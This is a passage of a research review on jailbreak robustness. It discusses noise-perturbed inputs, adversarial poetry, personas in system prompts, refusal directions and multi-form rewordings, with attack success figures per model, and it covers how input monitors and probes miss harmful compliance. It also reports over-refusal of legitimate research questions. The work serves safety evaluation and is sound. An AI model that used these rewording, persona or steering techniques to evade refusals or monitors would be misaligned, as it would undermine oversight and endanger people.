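Here $\alpha$ is a barrier fixed for each request, and $\eta$ is an extra barrier that varies between noisy copies of it. $\eta$ follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/\beta$, so when $\beta$ is small, most copies fail but an occasional one gets through. Averaged over the copies, the probability is $e^{-\alpha}\beta/(1+\beta)$. For a typical request to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, $\alpha$ is 1.81 and $\beta$ is 0.41, which gives about 4.7%.

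Requests differ widely around that typical value. In the fitted model, a request one standard deviation easier to break than average is about 3 times as likely to get an unsafe reply from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as a request one standard deviation harder, under the same noise. The ratio is about 34 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 44 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Random misspellings and changes of case, which a user could type, gave a ratio of about 12 on the 3B model. A value of $L$ estimated from average requests would therefore be far too low for the requests that are easiest to break.

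A noise level that is safe for one model can also be unsafe for another. Biroli needed noise of 0.080 per coordinate to bring the typical rate of unsafe replies to between 1% and 5% on Gemma-2-9B, but only 0.015 on Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama, the median rate rose from 0 at a noise level of 0.013 to 18% at 0.017.

In another experiment, Biroli took 120 noisy inputs to the 3B model and shifted the noise slightly in a direction linked to unsafe replies in the model's internal activity. This changed the noise by less than 2%, but unsafe replies rose from 5.6% to 16.4%. A shift the opposite way cut them to 2.2%, while shifts in random directions, even larger ones, left the rate at about 6%. The noise always had the same length, so all these inputs were equally far from the original request in straight-line distance.

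The rates are too high. They come from an automatic judge, Granite Guardian, and in a blind check Biroli found that only 14% of the replies it flagged on this model were harmful. The figure for HarmBench, a stricter judge, was 79%. Under HarmBench, the shift towards safety still reduced the rate from 0.73% to 0.14%, so the finding that direction matters does not depend on Granite Guardian.

The model's activations were a better predictor than the size of the noise. In the late layers of the 3B model, a linear predictor explained 67% of the variation between noisy copies of the same request. At the embedding layer it explained none, but that comparison is probably unfair because the predictor used only the last token of the prompt, which presumably belongs to the template and so had no noise added.

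### Does a shift of one degree break a safety classifier?

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) make a much more dramatic claim about small distances. They trained a simple classifier to recognize toxic comments from Qwen embeddings, then added noise to the embeddings. According to the abstract, noise of 0.02, or about 1 degree of rotation, cut the classifier's ROC-AUC from 85% to 50%. ROC-AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

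The angle is wrong for Gaussian noise, the main kind in the study. The formula adds an independent random number, with a standard deviation of 0.02, to each of the 896 coordinates of an embedding of length 1, so the noise has a total length of about $0.02\times\sqrt{896}\approx0.6$. The noise is nearly perpendicular to the embedding, so the angle is about $\arctan(0.6)$, or 31 degrees. The appendix uses the same per-coordinate noise in its attempted derivation of the point of failure.

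Another formula in the paper does give an angle of about 1 degree. It is for directional noise, which adds a single vector of length 0.02.

| Noise setting | Angle, noise in every coordinate | Angle, one vector of that length | Reported effect on ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17° | 0.6° | Drop of less than 5% |
| 0.02 | 31° | 1.1° | Falls to about 50% |
| 0.028 | 40° | 1.6° | Falls to 49.75% |

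But directional noise should hardly affect this classifier's ROC-AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. The formula adds the same vector to every embedding, so all the scores move by nearly the same amount and their order barely changes. Yet Sahoo and colleagues report that all three kinds of noise they tried, including directional noise, lowered ROC-AUC to between 46% and 52% at the largest setting. Either the code differs from the formula or there is an error somewhere. They give no separate result for directional noise at 0.02, so nothing in the paper supports a collapse at 1 degree.

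The appendix's explanation of the collapse also fails. It assumes a typical classifier score of about 1 and noise in that score of about 0.6. That much noise would reverse roughly 5% of the decisions, far too few to reduce the classifier to guessing.

If the noise setting applies to each coordinate, the classifier coped with a rotation of about 17 degrees and failed at 30 to 40, which is much less alarming. Watching the classifier's confidence would still give little warning, because average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73 while accuracy dropped to 51.7%. Comparing old and new embeddings of the same comments would work much better here, because their cosine similarity would fall to about 0.86 at a noise setting of 0.02.

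The noise simulates an update to the embedding model, while the comments stay the same. The study therefore does not test the effect of users rewording their requests. Sahoo and colleagues also list the size of the drift in real updates as unknown. For an input monitor, the study implies that the operator has to embed the reference set again and recheck the thresholds after any change of embedding model.

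## Harmful requests rewritten as verse

Rewriting a harmful request as a poem can also break refusal, although a poem is easier to notice than a stray space or a change of tense. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested this on 25 models from nine providers, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which newer models have since replaced.

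The researchers first wrote 20 harmful requests as poems by hand, in English and Italian. The paper's harmless sample uses a few rhymed lines about a baker's oven to ask how to make a layer cake. Each model answered each poem once, and on average 62% of the replies were unsafe. The researchers then had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, turn 1,200 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark, into verse. Each model answered every prompt once in prose and once in verse, and the average attack success rate was 8.1% for prose and 43.1% for verse. A reply counted as unsafe if at least two of three open models judged it unsafe.

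| Provider | 1,200 prompts in prose | The same prompts in verse | 20 hand-written poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% | 92% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% | 87% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% | 88% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% | 80% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% | 75% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% | 70% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% | 30% |

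The last column is an average over each provider's models. The converted prompts are better evidence about the effect of verse because each has a prose version to compare with. The hand-written poems worked better than the converted ones throughout the table, but the paper gives no results for those 20 requests in prose, and it calls the poems the "top 20", which suggests that the researchers kept the ones that worked best.

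Even on the converted prompts, the word "universal" in the title is too strong. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe replies to verse (0.6%) than to prose (2.3%), and GPT-5 nano's unsafe rate rose only from 0.8% to 1.5%. Bisconti and colleagues note that small models often did well, and suggest that these models may not understand what the poem is asking for. The GPT-5 family fits that explanation, but OpenAI's two open models contradict it, since the smaller gave unsafe replies to 23.3% of the poems and the larger to 8.9%. How each company trains its models seems to matter more than their size.

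The scoring rule counts willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe even when the reply is of little use. The three judges were also among the 25 models tested. The researchers compared the judges with human labels on 600 replies and report strong agreement. They think their success rates are probably too low, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that model judges tend to overcount unsafe replies. But the same judges scored replies to the prose prompts, so the scoring alone is unlikely to explain the 35-point gap between verse and prose.

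In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), the same lab later tested 31 models, most of them newer, with other literary styles, such as theological debate and stream of consciousness. Attack success rose from 3.8% for the original prompts to 55.1% for the rewritten ones, again with one attempt and three model judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate on the rewritten prompts (9.2%) and Gemini 3 Flash the highest (81.0%). The study isn't a clean retest of verse, because the rewritings also gave the model a scholarly task to perform on the text, and the judges were told to mark doubtful replies as unsafe. Still, the general weakness to literary rewriting seems to persist in newer models.

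### Which part of the poem matters

Turning a request into a poem changes its rhythm, word order, imagery and vocabulary at once. To separate the effects of these changes, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) studied one open model, Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off. The model replied once to each prompt, and gave unsafe replies to 125 of 1,197 prose prompts (10.44%) and 563 of 1,200 poems (46.92%). Three other models judged the replies, and human reviewers checked their verdicts.

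The researchers edited 30 prose-verse pairs one poetic device at a time. They removed the device from poems that had obtained unsafe replies and added it to prose that the model had refused. On average, an edit changed the outcome about 16% of the time in either direction. When they removed rhyme, the model refused 5 of the 30 poems, and when they added it, the model gave unsafe replies to 7 of the 30 prose prompts.

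These numbers are too small to rank the devices. The 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 30 is about 6% to 35%. The paper also reports no control edits, meaning rewordings that keep every poetic device. For some requests in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, small edits that kept the meaning flipped refusals more than 16% of the time, so a 16% change here could come from rewording alone.

The seven prose prompts were more informative than the count. The researchers had replaced explicit words with milder ones to make the lines rhyme, and they concluded that this replacement had changed the outcome. To test this, they put the explicit terms from the prose into the poems and removed them from the prose. The outcomes changed consistently, while substituting fairly neutral words had no such effect. The researchers give no counts for this test, so the size of the effect is unknown, but swapping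 explicit terms is the only change they describe as causal.

If most refusal examples name the harm outright, a model may learn to refuse partly because of those words, so a poem without them is more likely to get an answer. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspected something similar about rewriting requests in the past tense, which worked less well when the wording revealed the harm in any tense. This explanation also fits mismatched generalization. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) argues that verse is plentiful in pretraining data and scarce in the data used to align models.

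Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the poems succeed through milder vocabulary combined with an accumulation of stylistic oddities. The evidence for accumulation is weaker and comes mostly from worked examples. In one, a poem kept getting a harmful reply until the researchers had removed nearly all its devices. By then they had also removed the metaphors, presumably replacing them with plainer words, so vocabulary alone could explain that result.

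The model that wrote the verse was also told to disguise the request, so the rise from 10% to 47% measures the combined effect of verse and disguise. The same doubt may apply to the 2025 figures, because the follow-up used the same benchmark and rewriting model, although Bisconti and colleagues describe verse as the only manipulation in their experiment.

### Turning attention into 72 features

For each token that a language model writes, every attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far. The weights show which tokens the head is drawing information from. Sorokoletova and colleagues recorded them for the first 50 tokens of each reply. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers with 40 heads each, and prompts vary in length, so the researchers condensed the record into a list of fixed size:

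1. In each layer, they kept only the largest weight that any of the 40 heads gave to each prompt token.
2. They divided the 50 reply tokens into an early, a middle and a late phase.
3. They grouped the layers into four blocks with similar attention patterns: the first layer, the next four, the next two and the remaining 33.
4. They sorted the prompt tokens into six categories (figurative language, the harmful instruction, scene-setting, technical terms, function words such as "the", and punctuation) and averaged the weights within each.

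Three phases, four blocks and six categories give $3\times4\times6=72$ features. One is the average first-layer attention from the early part of the reply to the prompt's punctuation.

The researchers then trained three kinds of classifier on these features to tell verse from prose and to tell safe replies from unsafe ones. The second task compared replies within a single format, so that the classifier could not succeed just by recognizing poems.

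| Task | Logistic regression | Neural network | Support vector classifier | Always guessing the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse or prose | 98.5% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 50% |
| Safe or unsafe reply, prose only | 67.3% | 63.8% | 60.1% | 50% |
| Safe or unsafe reply, verse only | 65.8% | 67.1% | 65.4% | 53% |

The features carry some information about safety, but too little for a useful detector. Logistic regression had a ROC-AUC of 0.722 on the poems. If its scores are normally distributed with equal variance in each class, a threshold that flags 5% of the refused poems would catch only about a fifth of the poems that got unsafe replies.

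Sorokoletova and colleagues infer that the model recognizes verse well, but that it does so largely separately from detecting harm. Length may explain much of the classifier's near-perfect score for format. The poems were on average 3.3 times longer than the prose, and since each attention head's weights add up to 1, a token in a longer prompt tends to get less attention. Averaging within categories doesn't remove that effect. More attention to punctuation and function words pointed toward prose, which is what we would expect if the classifier were partly measuring length.

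The low scores for safety are also partly a result of the method. A person who read the first 50 tokens of a reply would usually know whether it was a refusal. A classifier that uses attention from those same tokens and is right only two thirds of the time must be relying on features that discard much of that information.

Attention may also be the wrong place to look for a predictor of safety. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 pairs of models before and after fine-tuning. Harmfulness was easiest to read from what attention adds to the model's internal state, especially in early layers. The push toward refusal came mainly from the MLP blocks (the other main component of each layer) near the end of the network. After fine-tuning, the last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 64% of the MLP blocks' positive contribution to refusal, up from 23%.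 Weng and colleagues measured attention's output, not its weights, so their results aren't directly comparable with those from the Qwen3-14B experiment. But the failure to predict safety from Qwen3-14B's attention weights leaves open whether activity in its later layers would predict it, as late-layer activity did in Biroli's noise experiment.

### What an input monitor would notice

Neither verse study reports distances between the poems and their prose versions. Sorokoletova and colleagues embedded the prompts, but used the embeddings to map topics. An encoder would probably register the change, because the poems are longer and add new imagery. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) found that style, as well as topic, affects how widely embeddings spread. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) grouped texts from three French collections into three clusters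 by their embeddings. With one OpenAI encoder, 67% of the texts landed in a cluster where their own collection was the largest, so the encoder only partly separated the collections.

A monitor that flagged every poem and no prose would catch 563 of the 688 unsafe replies (82%) in the Qwen3-14B data. It would classify 68% of the prompts correctly, about the same as the attention classifiers did within each format. But every poem in that dataset was a harmful request. If one in 100 poems sent to a real chatbot were harmful, and 47% of those got unsafe replies, only about one flag in 200 would point to an unsafe reply. Neither study tested harmless poems, so their data can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate.

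A developer also can't predict from a large distance how verse will affect a particular model. All 25 models in the 2025 study received the same 1,200 poems, so any given encoder would measure the same distances for all of them. But verse lowered unsafe compliance by 1.7 percentage points on Claude Haiku 4.5 and raised it by 67.9 points on DeepSeek-V3.1. Because no score computed from the inputs alone can distinguish those two cases, a developer who sees verse in the traffic has to test the model on it.

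The attention result carries over to input embeddings only loosely. The 72 features come from the tested model while it replies, whereas an encoder receives only the prompt, which should make prediction harder. But an embedding may reflect whether the wording is explicit or milder. The edits to the 30 pairs suggest that this difference is important, and the attention features mostly average it away. Training the same classifiers on embeddings of the 1,200 poems, with prompt length alone as a baseline, would show which effect is larger.

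## Ordinary personas in the system prompt

Changing the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a user's request, can also affect whether a model refuses, even if the request stays the same. Users usually cannot see these instructions. Anthropic's API has a separate field for them, while some other services take them as the first message of the conversation. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on biology questions with a system prompt that began "You are a helpful computational biology research assistant".

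Most businesses that build on a language model have a reason to give it a role or tone. A language school may want a patient tutor, and a bank short, formal answers. Neither persona is about safety, so a developer could easily assume that a safety test run without the persona still applies.

Personas can weaken refusal when someone chooses them for that purpose. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) gave three open models 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a persona likely to answer it. As judged by another language model, the rate of harmful responses was 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone and 65.3% to 88.5% with the personas. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports that adding personas to requests for hateful text reduced refusals, identified by keyword, from 96.2% to 29.5% on GPT-4o mini but only from 100% to 87.7% on Claude 3 Haiku. But in *PsychoSafe* (2026),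 a Qwen3.5 model complied less often with role-play versions of harmful requests than with the originals. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) also found that a "Safety Monitor" persona raised refusal of attacks on JailbreakBench from 53.2% to 70.9%.

### The same attacks under five personalities

In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (August 2026), Park, Kim and colleagues tested personas unrelated to harm. (This is a different group from the Park and colleagues who wrote *ASGuard*.) They used the existing attacks PAIR, LAA and AutoDAN on 50 AdvBench requests and seven open models. They prepared each attack with the model in its default state, then resent the same text under five system prompts.

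Each system prompt describes a person with one of the Big Five personality traits, a standard scheme in psychology. The prompt for openness, for example, describes someone imaginative who loves the arts. The models gave one reply per attack, with no randomness in the sampling. As in the past-tense experiment, a reply counted as a success only if GPT-4 rated it 10 out of 10. These are six of the 21 pairs of model and attack:

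| Model and attack | Default | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, LAA | 2% | 14% | 58% | 16% | 10% | 44% |
| Llama-2-13B, LAA | 14% | 38% | 14% | 18% | 6% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LAA | 90% | 82% | 86% | 38% | 52% | 72% |
| Llama-2-7B, AutoDAN | 16% | 16% | 16% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN | 54% | 58% | 42% | 36% | 2% | 48% |
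| Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR | 8% | 16% | 14% | 12% | 14% | 18% |

In 18 of the 21 pairs, at least one of the five personas raised the success rate. Even if the system prompt made no systematic difference, we would expect this in 17 or 18 pairs (ignoring ties), because the default would have the highest rate of the six prompts in only about one pair in six. Half of the 18 increases were 4 points or less, which is one or two requests out of 50. Of all 105 combinations of persona, model and attack, 52 had a higher success rate than the default, 33 had a lower one and 20 had the same.

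The largest changes are better evidence, because changes of that size are very unlikely to be noise. With the conscientious persona, LAA went from succeeding on one request to 29 on Llama-2-7B, and its success rate on the full set of 520 AdvBench requests rose from 1.5% to 53.9%. With the agreeable persona, AutoDAN's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2%.

But even the largest increase depended on how it was tested. On two other sets of harmful requests, a keyword check found that LAA never succeeded against Llama-2-7B under any persona. The gap between personas also narrowed with random sampling, which raised the default rate from 2% to as much as 20%. All seven models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, so the exact rates are probably a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

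Park and colleagues propose a stability score equal to 1 minus twice the standard deviation of the attack success rates across the six states. Under LAA, Llama-3-8B scores 0.88 and Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.62, although LAA's default success rates on the two models are almost equal (88% and 90%). Every persona made LAA less successful on both models. Because the standard deviation doesn't distinguish rises in the success rate from falls, Llama-3.1-8B gets a lower score for becoming harder to attack.

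### Role prompts that people share

The researchers also tried 15 role prompts from a public collection, such as "English Tutor" and "Data Analyst". On Llama-2-13B, LAA succeeded 14% of the time by default. With the role prompts, its success rate ranged from 4% for a performance engineer to 64% for a philosophy tutor.

On Llama-2-7B, all 15 roles raised LAA's success rate, from 2% to between 10% and 86%. The philosophy tutor was among the safer roles on this model, at 24%. The data analyst showed the opposite pattern, with 74% on the 7B model and 12% on the 13B model. As with verse, no distance between the texts could predict which model a role would weaken more.

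Small changes to a persona's wording also mattered. GPT-4o wrote ten close paraphrases of each personality prompt, and the researchers tested them on Llama-2-13B with LAA. When ranked by average attack success rate, the five personalities stayed in the same order as with the original prompts, which suggests that a persona's meaning has a consistent effect for a given model and attack. However, the attack succeeded more often with 46 of the 50 paraphrases than with their originals. It succeeded 6% of the time with the original agreeable persona and 32% of the time with one of its paraphrases. Developers may therefore need to retest a system prompt after rewording it.

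As with the stray space in the template, a monitor that embeds only the user's messages would measure no change. But the developer wrote the system prompt, so they don't need a monitor to discover this change. Repeating the safety test, including attacks, with the deployed system prompt would be a more direct check.

### Plain requests under the same personas

When Park and colleagues sent the harmful requests without an attack, the success rate was 0% on every model under every persona. The personas changed how well an existing attack worked, but none of them broke refusal alone. For any single model and persona, zero successes in 50 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

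Other personalities do seem to weaken refusal without an added attack. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four open models system prompts with a wider range of traits, including manipulative and narcissistic ones. Llama Guard 3 rated 17% to 32% of the replies to about 380 test prompts as unsafe on average, depending on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 17.3%, compared with 3.3% without a persona and 3.8% with a persona that was both conscientious and agreeable.

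The antisocial personas may account for much of the disagreement with the 0% result, but the two studies also used different requests and judges. The August study counted a reply only if GPT-4 gave it the maximum score, while the other study counted any reply that Llama Guard labeled unsafe. "Ordinary" personas may be fairly safe for plain requests, but developers of a comedy app with a rude, reckless character should not rely on the 0% result.

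In some newer deployed systems, refusal depends much less on the persona. Weidener and colleagues tested five models under several system prompts, including a senior researcher persona, with 36 biology questions and five tries at each. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every question about higher-risk organisms and toxins under every system prompt. Most of these refusals were responses blocked by Anthropic's interface, which suggests a separate filter that the persona barely affects. By contrast, Amazon Nova Pro refused none of the questions under the researcher persona and 86.7% of them when told to refuse in doubtful cases. These were legitimate research questions, so a high refusal rate is not necessarily good.

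Personas can also make models refuse harmless tasks. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, told models to take on identities such as "a Black person" or "a Muslim" while rating how offensive a text was. These personas raised over-refusal by about 13 points on Gemma-2 9B but had almost no effect on the Qwen2.5 models.

An increase in refusals therefore does not show that a model has become better at recognizing harm. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these two effects with signal detection theory. Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of safe ones, and let $z$ convert a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Then

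$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

Here $d'$ measures how well refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower $c$ means the model refuses both kinds of request more readily. Averaged over 13 models, $c$ was 0.55 under instructions to be helpful and 0.30 under instructions to refuse. If $d'$ stays at 2.4, close to the average, this drop in $c$ raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

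All 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused more readily, while changes in $d'$ were smaller and less consistent. The results for those two models come from only 28 to 30 requests each. The study also tested safety-related instructions rather than personalities.

### The refusal-related direction

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in these numbers that controls refusal. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through each of 13 open chat models and recorded the activations after the end of the request. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives an arrow, which they rescaled to length 1:

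$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}},\qquad \hat r=\frac{r}{\|r\|}$$

This produced a candidate for each layer and token position, and the researchers kept the one that controlled refusal best. Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga. Erasing it made the models answer many harmful requests. This is good evidence that the direction helps cause refusal. Researchers still estimate it the same way, as in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026).

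The projection of an activation $h$ onto this direction is $\hat r^{\top}h$, a number that measures how far $h$ extends along it. Moving $h$ any distance at right angles to this direction doesn't change the projection.

Park and colleagues estimated a related direction differently, by training a probe (a simple classifier) to predict, from the activation just before the reply, whether the attack would succeed. They trained it on 300 examples from Llama-2-13B under LAA (50 requests in six states). The probe's weights give the direction. A higher projection onto it means the attack is more likely to succeed, so the direction points roughly away from refusal.

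The probe's ROC-AUC on held-out examples was 0.971 to 0.976, depending on the layer. Personas with higher success rates also tended to have higher average projections, with a correlation of 0.94.

Both figures probably overstate the probe's performance. Each request appears six times in the data, and the researchers do not report keeping all six copies on the same side of the train-test split, so the probe may have partly learned which requests are easy to break. The correlation is also close to automatic, because a probe that separates successes from failures will tend to give higher average scores to personas with more successes. On the 15 role prompts, which were not in its training data, the AUROC fell to 0.890 and the correlation to 0.61. The probe's predictions are still useful at that level, but nobody has shown that this direction causes the attacks to succeed.

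### Movement along the direction and total distance

A two-dimensional example shows why a distance can miss what a projection detects. The first coordinate is the projection onto the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues define it, and the second represents everything else, such as tone. A request under the default system prompt is at $(5,0)$. Suppose the model refuses whenever the first coordinate is above 3.

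| Position under a persona | Total distance moved | Change in projection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(5,5)$ | 5 | 0 | Refusal |
| $(8,4)$ | 5 | +3 | Refusal |
| $(2,4)$ | 5 | -3 | Answer |
| $(2,0)$ | 3 | -3 | Answer |

The first three personas move the request equally far, but only one of them breaks refusal. The last persona moves it the least but also breaks refusal. A monitor that flags distances above 4 would raise two false alarms and miss one of the two failures. Distance has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a persona moves the request toward refusal or away from it.

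The problem is worse in real activations. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so a movement in a random direction typically has only about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64, of its length along any one direction. Nearly all of the total distance comes from changes unrelated to refusal.

Lu and colleagues found a similar problem with real personas. They gave models 275 roles and measured how far each role moved the model from its usual assistant character, along a direction between the default and the average role. They then asked the models an unrelated harmful question. Roles farther from the default tended to produce more harmful answers, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the default, yet the demon gave harmful answers more often. Harmful answers were very rare when the model stayed close to the default.

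A projection onto the refusal direction can also miss failures. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, added a direction for a compliant persona to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, although more than half of the replies became incoherent rather than harmful. The persona direction was almost at right angles to the refusal direction (cosine similarity -0.18). Removing it at the same layer restored refusals to 96.8%, and removing it two layers later restored them to 85.9%. Removing a random direction at that later layer had no effect. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes the refusal signal, but the persona prevents the model from acting on that signal.

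Another weakness of the refusal direction as an alarm is that it mostly catches requests the model already refuses, while an operator most needs to find the harmful ones it answers. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports a test in which the projection, with a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless requests, caught 94% of the harmful requests that the model refused but only 27% of those it answered.

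Outside monitors usually cannot read activations, but text embeddings may carry some of the same information. Lu and colleagues embedded users' messages with a small encoder and fitted a linear formula that explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how assistant-like the model's next reply was. This worked because they had measured the model's behaviour and could learn which directions in the embedding mattered. A distance from past inputs does not contain that information. They predicted persona rather than unsafe compliance, so the approach is untested for catching personas that help an attack.

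## The same request in five forms

Most experiments so far tested one kind of change, often one the researchers had reason to think would work. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, August 2026) compared several changes on the same requests and checked whether the harmful purpose survived. It is the most careful test so far of the claim that small changes break refusal, and it supports only part of that claim.

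They took 370 harmful requests from two public test sets, HarmBench and AdvBench, and prepared each in five forms: the original English, an English paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. For example, "How do people make candles?" might become "What is the way to produce candles?" as a paraphrase and "If someone ran out of candles, how might they make more?" as an indirect question. Five models, all since superseded, answered every version once at temperature 0, the least random setting.

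Some earlier studies had the model under test reword the requests itself, which mixes its skill at rewording with its willingness to answer. Zhou and colleagues wrote all the versions in advance and sent the same text to every model. Translation software, which never refuses, produced three of the four new forms. DeepSeek-V3, one of the five models they tested, wrote the fourth, the indirect questions.

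Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the replies, none of which came from an Anthropic model. It was given the original request and marked a reply unsafe only if the reply gave useful help with that request. A person also labelled 185 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. Their labels agreed closely with the judge's, with a kappa of 0.86 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and almost as closely on replies to the Chinese versions (0.82). The judge also rated 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed versions as keeping the harmful intent, but only 82% of the indirect questions.

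### One form at a time

These are the rates of unsafe compliance, with one attempt per version:

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 7.3% | 13.5% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.2% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.3% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
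| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 13.8% | 20.0% | 19.2% | 6.8% |

Zhou and colleagues compared each of the four new forms with the original on five models, which gave 20 comparisons. For each comparison, they counted the requests whose outcome changed and tested whether more changes went in one direction than chance would explain. After correcting for the 20 tests, they found six significant differences, five of which were decreases in unsafe outcomes. The only significant increase was for GPT-4o mini in Chinese, where 24 requests went from a safe outcome to an unsafe one and 2 went from unsafe to safe.

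The tests could easily have missed smaller effects. In a typical comparison, only 26 requests changed outcome, and the test would reliably detect a difference only if about 20 changed in one direction and 6 in the other, a change of about 4 percentage points in the rate.

Some of the decreases in unsafe replies are also weak evidence of safer behavior. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unsafe replies in three of the new forms, but it also refused less often, 59% to 63% of the time compared with 71% for the original form. In about three in ten of its replies to those new forms, it neither refused nor gave useful harmful help. The study cut off every reply at 256 tokens, so some answers may have ended before they reached the harmful details. DeepSeek-V3 refused the indirect questions more often than the originals, but some of those questions had lost their harmful purpose.

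Still, paraphrasing raised average unsafe compliance by at most 1.6 points, on GPT-4o, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to apply an old safety test to ordinary rewordings. Neuwinger and colleagues tested paraphrases on two sets of prompts, HarmBench and WildGuard, and attack success rose on only one. They suggest the results differed because a paraphrase of a direct HarmBench request mostly restates it, while many WildGuard prompts wrap the request in a misleading framing that a paraphrase can alter.

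### Adding up the failures

Similar averages can hide a lot of change, because different requests may fail in different forms. Here is an invented example with five requests:

| Request | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed | Indirect | Unsafe in any form? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Yes |
| B | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Yes |
| C | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Yes |
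| D | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | No |
| E | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | No |
| Unsafe rate | 20% | 20% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 60% |

The last column counts a request as a failure if it gets an unsafe reply in at least one form. The failure rate there is 60%, which is 20 percentage points above the rate for the worst single form (Chinese). Two of the five requests, B and C, get a safe reply in the original form and an unsafe one in another, so a test that used only the original form would miss them.

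The real figures follow the same pattern:

| Model | Original | Worst single form | Any of the five forms | Safe in the original, unsafe in another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% |

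The union exceeds the worst single form by 3.3 to 12.9 points. Zhou and colleagues stress that the confidence intervals for this gap exclude zero on every model, but that was close to guaranteed, because a union can't be smaller than its largest part and a single request that fails in another form but not in the worst one makes the gap positive. The size of the gap is more informative, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro the gap is large.

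Depending on the model, between 12% and 28% of requests failed in at least one of the five forms. If the forms failed independently at the rates in the first table, that range would be 26% to 58%, so the same requests tend to fail in more than one form. Between 44% and 75% of the requests that failed in any form failed in the original one.

The result changed little under two checks. When Zhou and colleagues removed the versions that had lost their harmful intent, the union on Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%. Leaving out the indirect questions barely changed the union on DeepSeek-V3. But three of the new forms came from the same translation software, and Zhou and colleagues did not choose the five forms to represent how people reword requests. A developer therefore can't use the study to determine how many forms are enough.

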